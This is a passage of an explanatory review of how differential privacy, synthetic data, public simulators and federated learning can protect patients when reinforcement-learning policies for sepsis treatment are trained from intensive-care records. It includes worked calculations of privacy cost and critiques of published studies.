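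A neural network has no table of counts to blur, so researchers add noise to its training instead. The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which Abadi and others adapted to neural networks in 2016. Ordinary training repeatedly calculates a *gradient*, the change to the network's weights that would best reduce its error on a few examples. DP-SGD changes this in three places:

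1. It picks a random batch of examples and calculates a separate gradient for each one.
2. It clips each gradient, meaning that it shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C down to length C. No example can then pull harder than any other.
3. It adds the gradients together and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C before updating the weights.

A program called an accountant tracks the privacy budget over thousands of updates. Choosing batches at random helps a great deal, because if each example has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in a batch, most updates reveal nothing about it.

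The noise affects large networks more. Suppose a batch contains 30 examples, each example's gradient is clipped to length 1, and the noise added for each weight has a standard deviation of 1. The combined gradient has a length of at most 30, while the noise in a network with 10,000 weights has a length of about 100. Training can still succeed because the noise averages out over many updates while the signal accumulates, but this takes a lot of data.

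Offline learning algorithms for treatment policies usually train on shuffled transitions, so ordinary DP-SGD clips each transition's gradient separately. The resulting privacy guarantee covers one four-hour step of a patient's stay, and under the group-privacy rule it is weaker for the whole stay.

### Learning inside a private simulator

*Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rio, Barlier and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRIMORL, a method that protects whole trajectories. PRIMORL first trains a group of neural networks to predict what happens after each action, then uses them as a simulator to train a policy.

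In each round, the program selects each trajectory with a small probability, 1 in 1,000 in most of the experiments. For each selected trajectory, it copies the networks, trains the copies on that trajectory alone, and measures how far their weights have moved. It clips these changes, averages them, adds noise, and updates the original networks. A patient with 18 steps therefore has no more influence than a patient with 5. A hospital could protect people with several admissions by training each copy on all of one person's stays and clipping the result.

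The policy then learns entirely from simulated trajectories. Similar methods without privacy mix in some real data, but Rio and colleagues leave it out so that training can continue as long as needed without using more of the privacy budget. The simulator may be wrong where the data is sparse, so they subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the networks are uncertain or disagree.

PRIMORL was tested on simulated control tasks, with 30,000 trajectories for each of the first three. The scores are out of 1,000, and δ was 0.00001.

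| Task | Comparable method without privacy | PRIMORL, less noise | PRIMORL, more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 796 | 817 (ε = 22.3) | 779 (ε = 5.1) |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 976 | 816 (ε = 85.0) | 758 (ε = 8.2) |
| Swinging up the pole, then balancing it | 805 | 772 (ε = 94.2) | 698 (ε = 17.0) |

With more noise, performance fell by 2%, 22% and 13%, and results varied more between training runs. For the balancing task at an ε of 8.2, the margin of error was ±187 points, so a developer who trained only one policy could get one much worse than the average.

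The method failed on a harder task, the simulated half-cheetah, which has 17 measurements and only 2,003 trajectories. Even a noise level of 0.001, hundreds of times lower than in the pole tasks, cut the score from about 10,900 to 3,700, and Rio and colleagues could not reach a reasonable ε. They attribute the failure to the small dataset and the larger number of measurements. The AI Clinician's training set, with 13,666 admissions and 48 variables, has both problems to some degree.

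The reported budgets are also slightly too low, because they leave out the information leaked by tuning the method's settings. Rio and colleagues acknowledge this, and that researchers usually consider budgets of this size too large to count as formal guarantees. They argue that such budgets can still protect people in practice. The calculation assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate version of the networks and only has to choose between two known datasets. A real attacker would have only the finished policy and limited information about the patient.

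That argument is plausible, but Rio and colleagues didn't test it by attacking their own policies. An ε of 22 allows a factor of more than three billion, so any protection at that level has to come from practical obstacles to an attack, not from the guarantee.

Rio and colleagues say that reaching an ε below 1 would take datasets orders of magnitude larger. With more trajectories, the program can average over more of them in each round, which makes the noise relatively smaller, and select each one less often, which reduces the privacy loss per round. Language models trained privately have reached strong guarantees with between a million and a billion users.

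### Protecting the doctor instead of the patient

A policy can also reveal how a particular doctor treats patients. In *Preserving Expert-Level Privacy in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Vinod and colleagues (2024) use sepsis care as an example. They suggest that doctors and clinics may worry about lawsuits, regulators or losing proprietary information, and might share records more readily if the policy couldn't expose their methods.

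Protecting a doctor is harder than protecting one trajectory, because each doctor contributes many. Under the group-privacy rule, the ε for a doctor with 20 patients would be 20 times the ε for one trajectory. Sharma and colleagues reduce this privacy loss by looking for parts of trajectories where most doctors would have done the same thing. For each recorded sequence of treatments, the program calculates the probability that each doctor would have chosen it for that patient, and adds up the probabilities. If the total, plus noise, is above a threshold, any one doctor has hardly any influence, and the policy can train on that sequence without noise. The program trains on the rest with DP-SGD, using at most one transition from each doctor in a batch.

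They tested this on four simulated tasks, including the HIV treatment simulator, with 3,000 simulated experts who supplied 20 trajectories each. At an ε of 10, the policies did nearly as well as those trained without privacy and better than those from DP-SGD alone. In the HIV task and one other, swinging up a jointed arm, the best policy used only the sequences that needed no noise. In the arm task, the program examined 25 of the 60,000 trajectories, and by the paper's formulas, a sequence qualified only if about 1,000 of the 3,000 experts would have chosen it.

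Real doctors may agree less often than the simulated HIV doctors, who differed mainly in how heavily they weighed the drugs' side effects, by no more than about 8% either way. Sharma and colleagues also assume that the program has access to what every doctor would do in every situation. In a hospital, it would have to rely on a model of each doctor, built from that doctor's past decisions.

This method may leave patients exposed, and Sharma and colleagues make clear that patient privacy is a separate goal. The test checks whether the treatment was typical for a patient in that condition, not whether the condition itself was rare. A patient with extremely unusual blood results and routine treatment could pass, and the policy would then train on those results without any noise.

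### Newer methods

Theoretical work since PRIMORL has mostly followed the same principles. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2026) adopts Qiao and Wang's approach to offline learning, with ρ as the privacy budget and one trajectory as the unit of protection. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) also protects whole trajectories, but its policy learns from fresh data it collects itself. According to the paper, methods that store and reuse data need more careful privacy accounting. Offline learning from patient records is one of these methods.

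Other policies keep learning as they treat new patients. Ordinary differential privacy is too strict for them, because a patient's treatment has to depend on that patient's own condition. Researchers instead use *joint differential privacy*, which limits what other patients' recommendations reveal about a patient, but lets that patient's own recommendations depend on their data. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) applies it to a setting where rewards can change over time, and also protects the final policy, so the hospital could publish it.

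*Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (He and Zhou, 2026) gives the first guarantees for private learning of this kind that aren't limited to tables or weighted sums. The total shortfall over K patients grows as K^(3/5), so the average per patient shrinks as more people are treated. He and Zhou also found fundamental gaps in recent results for the simpler weighted-sum case. A privacy guarantee can fail if its proof is wrong or the software adds the noise incorrectly, so a hospital should have both checked before relying on the stated ε.

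Methods for a single treatment decision are closer to medical use. *Differentially Private Learners for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Schröder, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2025) presents a private way to estimate how much a treatment helps different kinds of patient, and tests it on synthetic and real-world data. *Differentially Private Two-Stage Empirical Risk Minimization with Applications to Individualized Treatment Rule* (Lee and Chen, 2026) gives a method for learning a rule that chooses the treatment. The method first weights the records so that treated and untreated patients are comparable, then fits the rule with added noise. One patient can affect both stages, so Lee and Chen set the noise to cover the patient's influence on the whole process. The same caution applies to policies that choose treatments over time. If a developer uses patients' records to group their conditions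 into 750 states and then adds noise only to the counts, the groups can still depend on a single patient.

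## What does differential privacy cost in the quality of treatment advice?

Qiao and Wang concluded that differential privacy barely reduces the quality of treatment advice once a dataset reaches a medium size. Their simulations had two states and 100 treatments. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 states, and its developers had about 17,000 admissions to learn from. The calculation below applies Qiao and Wang's formulas to a problem of that size, which they did not do.

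### A calculation for sepsis

The inputs are 750 states, 25 treatments, 18 four-hour steps and 17,000 patients with one stay each. The privacy parameter ρ is 1, which corresponds to an ε of about 7.8 at a δ of 0.00001. The calculation allows a 0.01 chance that some of the noise exceeds its expected range.

The method counts how many patients received each treatment in each state at each step, adds noise to every count, and ignores treatments whose noisy count is no higher than a threshold:

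E = 4 × √(18 × ln(4 × 18 × 750² × 25 / 0.01)) ≈ 4 × √(18 × 25.3) ≈ 85

There are 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and treatment. Each patient is in one of them at any given step, so the average combination has 17,000 / 18,750 = 0.9 patients. The noise has a standard deviation of √(2 × 18) = 6. At most about 200 combinations could pass the threshold, and only if each had about 85 patients. With an ε of about 1, the threshold would rise to about 600 patients, and at most 28 combinations could pass.

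The AI Clinician uses one table for all 18 steps, so each combination gets more visits. But with one table, a patient who spends three days in one state on one treatment adds 18 to a single count. Replacing that patient could lower one count by 18 and raise another by 18, with the same changes among the next-state counts. Δ² is therefore 4 × 18² = 1,296, and the noise variance is half that. Qiao and Wang's proof doesn't cover the single-table version, so the second column below scales up their threshold in line with the noise.

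| | Separate table for each step | One table for all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average visits per combination | 0.9 | 16 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 6 | 25 |
| Threshold | 85 | about 340 |
| Most combinations that could pass | 200 of 18,750 | about 900 of 18,750 |

Real visits are less evenly spread, which helps a little. In the AI Clinician's training set, 72.5% of combinations never occurred, and Komorowski and colleagues report an average trajectory of 14.4 steps. The combinations that did occur therefore averaged about 38 visits, which is more than the noise but far below 340. At that trajectory length, at most about 720 combinations could reach 340 visits. That is fewer than one per state, and a policy needs at least two options in a state to have a choice.

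A hospital would need about 1.6 million patients for the average combination to reach the threshold at every step. It could instead cut the 750 states to about ten, but it could then hardly distinguish a patient with failing kidneys from one with failing lungs.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes how the loss from privacy shrinks as patients are added, but the theorem is little help with only 17,000. Suppose the rarest combination that doctors' choices produce occurs in 1 patient in 1,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem's privacy term for 17,000 patients is then nearly 8,000, while the worst possible policy loses only 18. The term would fall to 1 at about 130 million patients.

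Formulas like these greatly understate how well the methods work in practice. The guarantee for Qiao and Wang's second method, which uses features instead of counts, holds only when the number of patients exceeds a threshold that grows with the 14th power of the number of steps. For 18 steps, that power alone is about 4 × 10¹⁷. The version without privacy has the same condition, yet both versions learned useful policies from at most 1,000 simulated trajectories. A developer could shrink the constants and get a better policy than the theorem guarantees, but the counts would stay the same, and a count of 0.9 is almost useless to the program under noise of 6.

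### Rare treatments disappear first

When a learned policy's recommendations differ from ordinary care, they often rest on very few patients. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from MIMIC-III and examined the 100 states where doctors had most rarely chosen the treatment it recommends. On average, doctors had given the recommended treatment 6.4 times per state, compared with 154.5 times for their usual treatment. These states accounted for 26.2% of all transitions in the training data.

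In one patient state, most measurements were close to normal, and the most common treatment was a small amount of fluid. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor. Doctors had given that combination six times out of 632, and all six patients survived, whereas 13 of the 161 patients on the usual treatment died. Ji and colleagues followed one patient in this state who was recovering well from heart surgery, and concluded that the recommended doses would probably have raised her risk of fluid on the lungs.

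Noise with a standard deviation of 25 would hide a count of six. In states with counts this small, a private policy would probably stay closer to what doctors usually do, and its estimated value would fall because it had lost the treatments that appeared excellent. Much of that loss might not be real, so a drop in estimated value can overstate the harm to patients. However, the noise would also hide a rare treatment that really did work.

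### A private policy trained on real sepsis records

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closest to directly measuring how differential privacy affects the quality of treatment advice, in *Integrating differential privacy in deep reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment*. They trained a neural network on MIMIC-III to use 47 measurements to recommend one of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. The reward was +15 if the patient survived and −15 if not. They trained the network with DP-SGD, which adds noise to protect privacy, and compared it with the same network trained without noise. They grouped patients by SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure.

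| Severity | Change in estimated mortality at ε = 8 |
|---|---|
| Mild (SOFA below 5) | +0.6% |
| Moderate (SOFA 5 to 15) | +4.6% |
| Severe (SOFA above 15) | −4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the method works without a significant loss of accuracy. Whether that is fair depends on whether their percentages are percentage points or relative changes, which the paper doesn't specify. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) reports a mortality of 13.7% for sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. From that baseline, an increase of 4.6 percentage points would raise mortality to 18.3%, or one extra death for every 22 patients. A relative increase of 4.6% would raise it to 14.3%, or one extra death for about every 160.

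The figures are more naturally read as percentage points, because they describe differences between mortality rates. On that reading, differential privacy would raise mortality by more than the entire reduction that Raghu and colleagues estimated for policies of this kind trained without it. They estimated that such policies could lower mortality by 1.8 to 3.6 points.

The ε = 8 guarantee in Wang and colleagues' paper almost certainly protects one four-hour step, not a patient's whole record. They clip the gradient of "every single example" but don't define an example. They copied their design from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), which trained on batches of 32 transitions, each a four-hour step, drawn from the whole dataset.

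For a patient with 18 steps, the general group-privacy rule gives an ε of 8 × 18 = 144 and a δ far above 1, which guarantees nothing. Treating the privacy loss as Gaussian noise keeps δ at its original 0.000001 but gives an ε of about 420. The same method gives about 280 for a 14-step stay, which is close to the average. Protecting an entire 18-step stay with an ε of 8 would require an ε of about 0.4 per step in training. The strictest setting in the paper's tests of learning speed was 2, and estimated mortality rose increasingly steeply as ε fell. Protecting a patient's whole stay would therefore probably worsen treatment advice by much more than the published figures show.

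Even the guarantee for a single step may overstate the protection. The calculation of ε assumes that every example is equally likely to enter a batch, but the network's design includes prioritised replay, which favours the transitions the network has predicted worst. These are likely to come from unusual patients. Wang and colleagues dropped prioritised replay "at low ε" because it slowed learning, but they don't say whether 8 counts as low.

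The death rates are estimates because no patient received the policy's advice, and the team doesn't explain in the main text how it made them. Raghu and colleagues, whose work the team followed, sorted the Q-values of past patients into bins and calculated the share of patients who died in each bin. This gave them a curve for converting a policy's estimated value into a death rate. When they checked the curve against the doctors' results, it gave a death rate of 13.9%, give or take 0.5 points, close to the true 13.7%. The 0.6% change for mild cases is about the size of that margin.

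The larger problem is that the value used in the curve relies on the model's own prediction when the policy and the doctor choose different doses. A model trained with noise may therefore be wrong both about which dose is best and about how well it would work.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the noise added for privacy helped the sickest patients by making the network explore more. The private policy recommended more vasopressor for severe patients than the ordinary policy did, and its doses were closer to those their doctors gave. Noise can change the weights a network learns, but offline learning never tries a new dose on anyone, so the only evidence about high doses comes from the existing records.

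Raghu and colleagues found very few data points for SOFA scores above 15 and advised against relying on their policy for those patients. Their conversion curve is also least regular at low values, where examples are scarce. Wang and colleagues found no clear pattern among severe patients and excluded them from later experiments.

Chance alone could produce a change like this. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), Lu, Shahn and colleagues trained the same type of network several times on MIMIC-III, changing only the random starting weights. Depending on the run, the policy recommended no vasopressor at 27% to 48% of time steps, although the policies' estimated values were similar. Wang and colleagues took the median of 24 runs when they measured learning speed, but they give no margin of error for mortality. A fair comparison would train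 many policies with and without noise and check whether the difference between the two groups is larger than the variation within each.

### Noise in the wrong place

Noise can also shift advice in a consistent direction. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so methods that learn from records often weight patients to make the treated and untreated groups comparable. In the most common scheme, a patient counts 50 times if they received a treatment that doctors choose for only 2% of similar patients.

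Lee and Chen explain that adding noise to these weights is risky because even small changes can upset the balance the weights create between the groups. The treatment then looks harmful again because sicker people received it. Their method leaves the weights exact, keeps them secret, and adds noise only to the finished rule. In simulations and on a benchmark, it did better than private methods designed for the worst possible weights. Weights chosen directly to balance the groups often did better than the 1-in-50 kind, which give a single unusual patient so much influence.

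An earlier method in *A Differentially Private Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization Procedure* (2023) treats the choice of treatment as a classification problem and weights people by how much they benefited. Both methods make a single decision. Researchers evaluating a policy with 18 decisions in a row multiply such weights together, so the same danger is probably greater for such a policy.

### Why small groups lose the most

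The noise is the same size for every group, so it distorts the figures for small groups most. Those groups also tend to be the most exposed to membership inference. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) also found this pattern in ordinary prediction models, tested on datasets that include a survey of medical spending.

One remedy is to model each group separately, so that the majority's data doesn't dominate. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tested this on programs that generate artificial records. Separate models generally reduced the unfairness, but under strong privacy they produced worse data overall and put the minority at a disadvantage, because its statistics came from fewer people and the noise overwhelmed them. In one of the programs, a looser privacy budget of 10 or 100 made the data less fair than a strict one did, because it made the algorithm stop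 early.

In neural networks, clipping adds to the problem. According to *SoftAdaClip* (2025), patients from minority groups often have larger gradients because the model fits them less well. If the limit is 1, a typical patient's gradient of 0.8 is unchanged, while an unusual patient's gradient of 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size. The model then learns less from the patients it fits worst. For methods that adjust the limit during training, *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) proposes setting a minimum limit as a partial remedy. This improved results for the worst-served groups, and none of the alternatives tested did better both overall and for those groups.

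*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, finds that the effect of differential privacy on accuracy depends heavily on context, and that some models lose accuracy mainly for groups with few examples.

The most relevant experiment for treatment policies is older. Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, trained prediction models on 21,877 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, using the first 24 hours of each. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who didn't, so 0.5 is guessing. These are the results for their simple weighted-sum models:

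| What the model predicts | Without privacy | With privacy | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.82 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| A stay of more than three days | 0.69 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Start of vasopressors | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

With differential privacy, neural networks did worse on two of the three tasks, falling to 0.53 for death and 0.68 for vasopressors. Performance dropped most where the outcome was rare, which is why predictions of death suffered more than predictions of vasopressor use, despite a looser privacy budget. Death is also the source of all negative reward in a sepsis policy. Accuracy fell on a larger dataset too, from 0.84 to 0.49 on 112,120 chest X-rays.

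Even with an ε of about 350,000, which guarantees no meaningful privacy, the weighted-sum model's score for predicting death fell from 0.82 to 0.76. That setting added very little noise, so clipping probably caused much of the drop. Suriyakumar and colleagues used standard methods without adapting them to medicine, and newer kinds of clipping might do better.

They found no significant widening of the gaps between ethnic groups on the usual fairness measures, and suspect this is because the private models were poor for everyone. So they used influence functions, which estimate how much each training record contributes to a prediction. With strong privacy, Black patients' records lost much of their helpful influence on predictions for other Black patients, and records from the largest groups dominated. A treatment policy trained this way could base its advice to a Black patient mostly on how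 white patients responded, and a standard fairness check might not detect this.

For the same reason, the improvement Wang and colleagues reported for severe sepsis is harder to believe. Severe patients were the smallest group, so noise should have degraded the advice for them most.

### Which ε is acceptable in medicine?

Wang and colleagues describe an ε below 10 as strong protection. Others have set much lower limits, and accepted values may have risen over time. According to *Differentially private release of medical microdata* (2020), medical work typically used 0.1 to 2. *Evaluation of Open-Source Tools for Differential Privacy* (2023) cites Microsoft's guidance of 1 to 3. *DP-CARE* (2025), which presents a classifier for mental health posts on social media, gives 1 to 8 as the usual range for healthcare and language tasks. *MediNet* (2026), a platform for training medical models, recommends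 against going above 10. These figures come from remarks in papers about different tasks, not from surveys, so the evidence for a trend is only suggestive.

Leaving δ aside, an attacker's 1% suspicion that someone is in the data can rise to at most 7% when ε is 2, 17% when ε is 3 and 97% when ε is 8.

People who accept higher privacy budgets argue that the budget describes a worst case that real attackers rarely approach, and that strict budgets ruin the model. DP-CARE's developers say that budgets below 1 often cause severe losses in performance, and Suriyakumar and colleagues' results support them. Critics respond that the guarantee was the reason for choosing differential privacy over simpler protections, and that it weakens as the budget grows. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (2025) warns that, once the budget is large, the theory no longer translates easily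 into real privacy. It cites researchers who have treated budgets anywhere from 0.1 to nearly 10 as small or acceptable.

Under the same framework, the meaning of ε depends on the unit of protection, which can matter more than the value of ε in treatment research. Suriyakumar and colleagues' ε of 3.5 covers a patient's whole 24-hour record. Wang and colleagues' ε of 8 looks only about twice as loose, but it covers less than a full stay, and the equivalent for a full stay is several hundred. A rule that accepted any ε below 10 would approve both despite this difference.

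Each training job on the same data adds to the privacy loss, so MediNet gives each dataset a lifetime privacy budget, deducts what each job uses, and rejects jobs once the budget runs out. With a budget of 10, researchers could train ten models that each use 1. A hospital could enforce this limit on its own records, but imposing it on MIMIC would be hard because thousands of researchers already have access.

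A hospital could instead start from the attack it wants to prevent. For example, to rule out an attack that identifies 60% of the patients in the training data at a 0.1% false-positive rate, it would keep ε below 6.4 for everything the policy learns from one patient's data. It would then train the policy within that limit and compare the policy's estimated results with those of its own doctors, allowing for the uncertainty in both. If the private policy didn't beat ordinary care, raising ε until it did would increase patients' privacy risk for a benefit that off-policy evaluation can barely measure.

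## Can a policy be trained without handing over the records?

Differential privacy limits what a finished policy reveals, but whoever trains the policy still needs the records. When a university or company does the training, the hospital normally sends it a copy, which a thief could steal. Hospitals can reduce this exposure in four ways. They can release artificial records, train a policy jointly while each keeps its own records, encrypt the records so that an outside computer can process them without the key, or control who uses the real records and what those users take away.

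### Artificial records

Synthetic data comes from a generator, a program that learns the statistical patterns in real records and produces new records with similar patterns. The data may not be anonymous, even though none of the artificial patients exists. A generator can memorise its training data, and some of its artificial patients may then be near copies of real ones.

*A Multifaceted Benchmarking of Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Models* (2022) tests generators against three attacks. In membership inference, the attacker compares a known person's record with every synthetic record and treats a very close match as a sign that the person was in the real data. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a patient's record and uses the synthetic data to guess the rest. In identity disclosure, the attacker links a synthetic record to a real person and learns something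 new about them.

*CEHR-GPT* (2024) presents a generator of whole patient timelines and checks its privacy with a common type of membership test. The test takes 10,000 patients from the training data and 10,000 from outside it, and labels a patient a member if their record lies within a fixed distance of a matched synthetic record. The paper repeats this 100 times and reports an F1 score, which combines the share of members the test identifies with the share of its member labels that are correct. But the test uses the same cut-off for every patient and gives one score for all of them. Knolle and colleagues found that diagnostic models with low average risk exposed a few patients almost completely, and a generator could do the same.

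*Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) concludes that such models preserve privacy. Its simulated attackers had the synthetic data and, in some tests, a reference set of other records. It excluded attackers with access to the generator itself, arguing that such access is rare and easy to prevent. That exclusion is reasonable if the hospital publishes only the synthetic records and keeps the generator private.

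A published generator can reveal which records it was trained on. In *PrivORL*, Gong and colleagues attacked generators they had trained on robot data without differential privacy. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attack with full access to the generator identified 86% of the training transitions in two robot tasks and 9% to 13% in three maze tasks.

### Synthetic data with a guarantee

PrivORL itself, which Gong and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, is the first method that generates data for offline reinforcement learning with differential privacy. It has three stages:

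1. Train a generator on public data. The generator is a diffusion model. The program adds random noise to real records, and a neural network learns to predict that noise. To make a new record, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.
2. Continue the training on the sensitive data with DP-SGD, which limits the influence of each transition or trajectory and adds noise.
3. Generate artificial records and train policies on them.

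The last stage doesn't use the real records, so it consumes none of the privacy budget ε. A hospital could release the artificial records once and let researchers train hundreds of policies on them, whereas each policy they trained directly on the real records would use up more of the budget.

A policy can learn only about treatments that appear in its data, so the generator needs to produce varied records. During the first stage, PrivORL scores how unfamiliar each artificial record is and replaces 30% of each training batch with the most unfamiliar ones. With a higher share, the scores eventually fell, and Gong and colleagues warn that too much variety can produce erroneous data. In medicine, such an error might be an artificial patient who recovers on a dose that no real patient survived. A hospital would need to test its policy on real records, because testing on the same synthetic data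 would not reveal the mistake.

Gong and colleagues tested PrivORL on simulated mazes and robots, with no clinical data. These are the average scores in the mazes, across three learning algorithms, on a scale where 100 is very good:

| What the policies learned from | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transitions | 51.9 | 69.3 |
| Synthetic trajectories | 30.2 | 41.8 |
| Real data, no privacy | 78.6 | 78.6 |

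The best of the older private methods scored 11.7 and 18.9 on transitions, so PrivORL is a large improvement. It also protected against the attack, which identified between 0.6% and 1.9% of the training transitions at a 1% false-positive rate, close to guessing. The paper reports this test only for the version that protects transitions.

The scores under whole-trajectory protection matter more for patients. An ε of 1 for each four-hour step gives a patient with an 18-step stay a total ε of about 23, if the privacy loss behaves like Gaussian noise. Protecting the whole trajectory at an ε of 1 lowered the maze policies' scores by more than 60%.

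The mazes are also easier than sepsis because their transitions are smaller. A maze transition contains 11 numbers, while a sepsis transition would contain about 97: 47 measurements before the treatment, 47 after it, two doses and a reward. That is closer to the 130 numbers per transition in a robot kitchen task, where policies scored about 23 when trained on real data, 13 on synthetic transitions at an ε of 10, and 7 on synthetic trajectories.

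The other is the public data. For each maze, the team used the other mazes, which had the same robot but different layouts, as public data. On one maze, leaving out the public-data stage cut the score by about a quarter. The closest equivalent for a hospital would be another hospital's intensive-care records, such as MIMIC, and the noise would not protect those patients.

### A simulator that anyone can download

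Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) took a simpler approach in *ICU-Sepsis*, using the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III to build a simulator in the style of the AI Clinician. They put the simulator's tables online, where anyone can use them without the training course and signed agreement that MIMIC requires.

The main table has a row for each combination of 716 states and 25 treatments, and the row gives the probability of moving to every other state. Choudhary and colleagues keep a treatment in a state only if doctors gave it there more than 20 times, up from the AI Clinician's threshold of five. They replace the row for any rarer treatment with the average of the rows they kept. They did this to make the probabilities more accurate, but their threshold, like the AI Clinician's, also gives some privacy.

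The threshold doesn't apply to the next states, which keep their exact proportions:

p(s′ | s, a) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a)

Here C(s, a) is the number of times patients in state *s* received treatment *a*, and C(s, a, s′) is the number of those times they moved to state s′. Suppose doctors gave a treatment 21 times in a state and one of those patients died in the next step. The table would list the chance of death as 1/21, or 4.76%. Every entry in that row is a multiple of 1/21, so a reader could often work out the original counts and see which entries come from one patient.

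ICU-Sepsis offers no formal privacy guarantee, because its counts have no added noise and its fixed threshold has the same weakness as the AI Clinician's. Choudhary and colleagues defend the release by saying that the tables contain only broad summaries of records that were already de-identified. They also cite their university's ethics board, which judged that the project posed minimal or no risk, and MIMIC's creators, who accept the publication of models as long as nobody can easily reconstruct a patient's data from them.

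Reconstructing a trajectory looks hard. The average patient contributed about 13 steps, so each state averages roughly 300 visits. An attacker might see that one patient moved from one state to another, but could not then tell which of the roughly 300 visits to the second state was that patient's.

Membership inference looks easier. If a patient was in the data, every step of that patient's stay must have a probability above zero, except steps where the simulator replaced the treatment. A zero at any other step would prove that the patient was not in the data. If each step of an outsider's stay had an 80% chance of appearing in the table anyway, all 13 steps would appear for only about 5% of outsiders, but for every member. The 80% is a guess, and nobody has reported trying this attack. The attacker would also need nearly the full chart, which would normally already show that the patient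 had sepsis.

Adding noise would close this gap but greatly reduce accuracy. In the earlier calculation for a single table, an ε of about 8 requires noise with a standard deviation of 25, which is more than the 21 cases that a whole row can be based on.

The simulator is useful for comparing algorithms, but a policy trained on it isn't fit to treat patients. Choosing treatments at random keeps 78% of the simulated patients alive, the same as copying the doctors, because the simulator contains only treatments that doctors often gave. The best possible policy keeps 88% alive. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) warns that scores on this benchmark are not clinical evidence, and that a treatment isn't unsafe just because doctors rarely gave it.

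Even so, the simulator probably improves privacy overall. The algorithms that Choudhary and colleagues tested needed between 105,000 and 387,000 simulated patients before their results settled, far more than MIMIC contains. Researchers who only want to test an algorithm no longer need a copy of the records.

### Sharing what a model learned

Many hospitals treat too few sepsis patients to train a model alone. *Improving Early Sepsis Onset Prediction Through Federated Learning* (2025) cites research showing that this is true of the average American hospital. Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model while each keeps its records. In a typical round:

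1. A central server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients.
3. Each hospital sends back the updated model, or only the changes.
4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and starts the next round.

For example, three hospitals with 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 patients might estimate the value of one treatment in one state at 60, 50 and 20. The server would set the value to 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 49.

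*Federated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for training treatment policies in which sites exchange information only once. Each site learns its own policy and estimates how valuable each state is. It then calculates totals across its patients, such as the sum of each patient's weight multiplied by their blood pressure, and sends these to the other sites. Each site combines the totals it receives with its own records to update its policy.

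The method treats some effects as common to all sites and others as specific to one. If *d*₀ effects are common and *d*₁ are specific, the bound on how far a site's policy falls short of the best one is proportional to:

√(d₀ / N + d₁ / n)

N is the number of patients at all sites and n is the number at one site. With ten equal hospitals, the bound falls by 68% if the hospitals share every effect, but by 26% if they share only half. Hospitals that treat very different patients therefore gain less from working together.

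Zhou and colleagues applied this to 25,568 sepsis trajectories from MIMIC-IV, with three levels of fluid and five four-hour steps. The reward was based on lactate, a blood marker of sepsis severity, rather than on survival. The federated policy scored significantly better than the policies each site learned alone, and better than a majority vote among them. However, the "sites" were nine care units in one Boston hospital's database, so no legal or technical barrier separated their records. The scores are also uncertain because they come from off-policy evaluation.

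Later work has mostly extended the theory or moved to other tasks. *Federated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a different paper with the same main title, proves that it is enough for the hospitals together to cover the best policy's treatments, so a hospital that never stocks a drug can benefit from one that does. Rengarajan, Ragothaman and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Ensemble-Directed Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that combining standard federated learning with a standard offline algorithm can produce poor policies. On simulated control tasks, their own method did better than this combination and even better than training on the pooled data. They also ran it on a mobile robot. *Federated Offline Policy Learning* (2023) covers single decisions, using data from several differing sources.

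Duke University's *A Federated Learning Framework for Ethical Dynamic Treatment Allocation Across Heterogeneous Hospitals* announces the most clinical of these studies. Using real COVID-19 data, the researchers found that hospitals could learn faster, and from fewer patients' data, which treatments work. The result is promising, but it concerns choosing between treatments as evidence arrives, and it doesn't show much about learning a long sequence of doses from old records.

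### How updates leak

Tian, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving*, trained a model to predict sepsis and found it nearly as accurate as one trained on pooled records. They also claim that their approach works while "fundamentally avoiding privacy leakage". This claim is too strong, because the updates shared in federated learning are computed from patients' records, and the records can sometimes be reconstructed from them.

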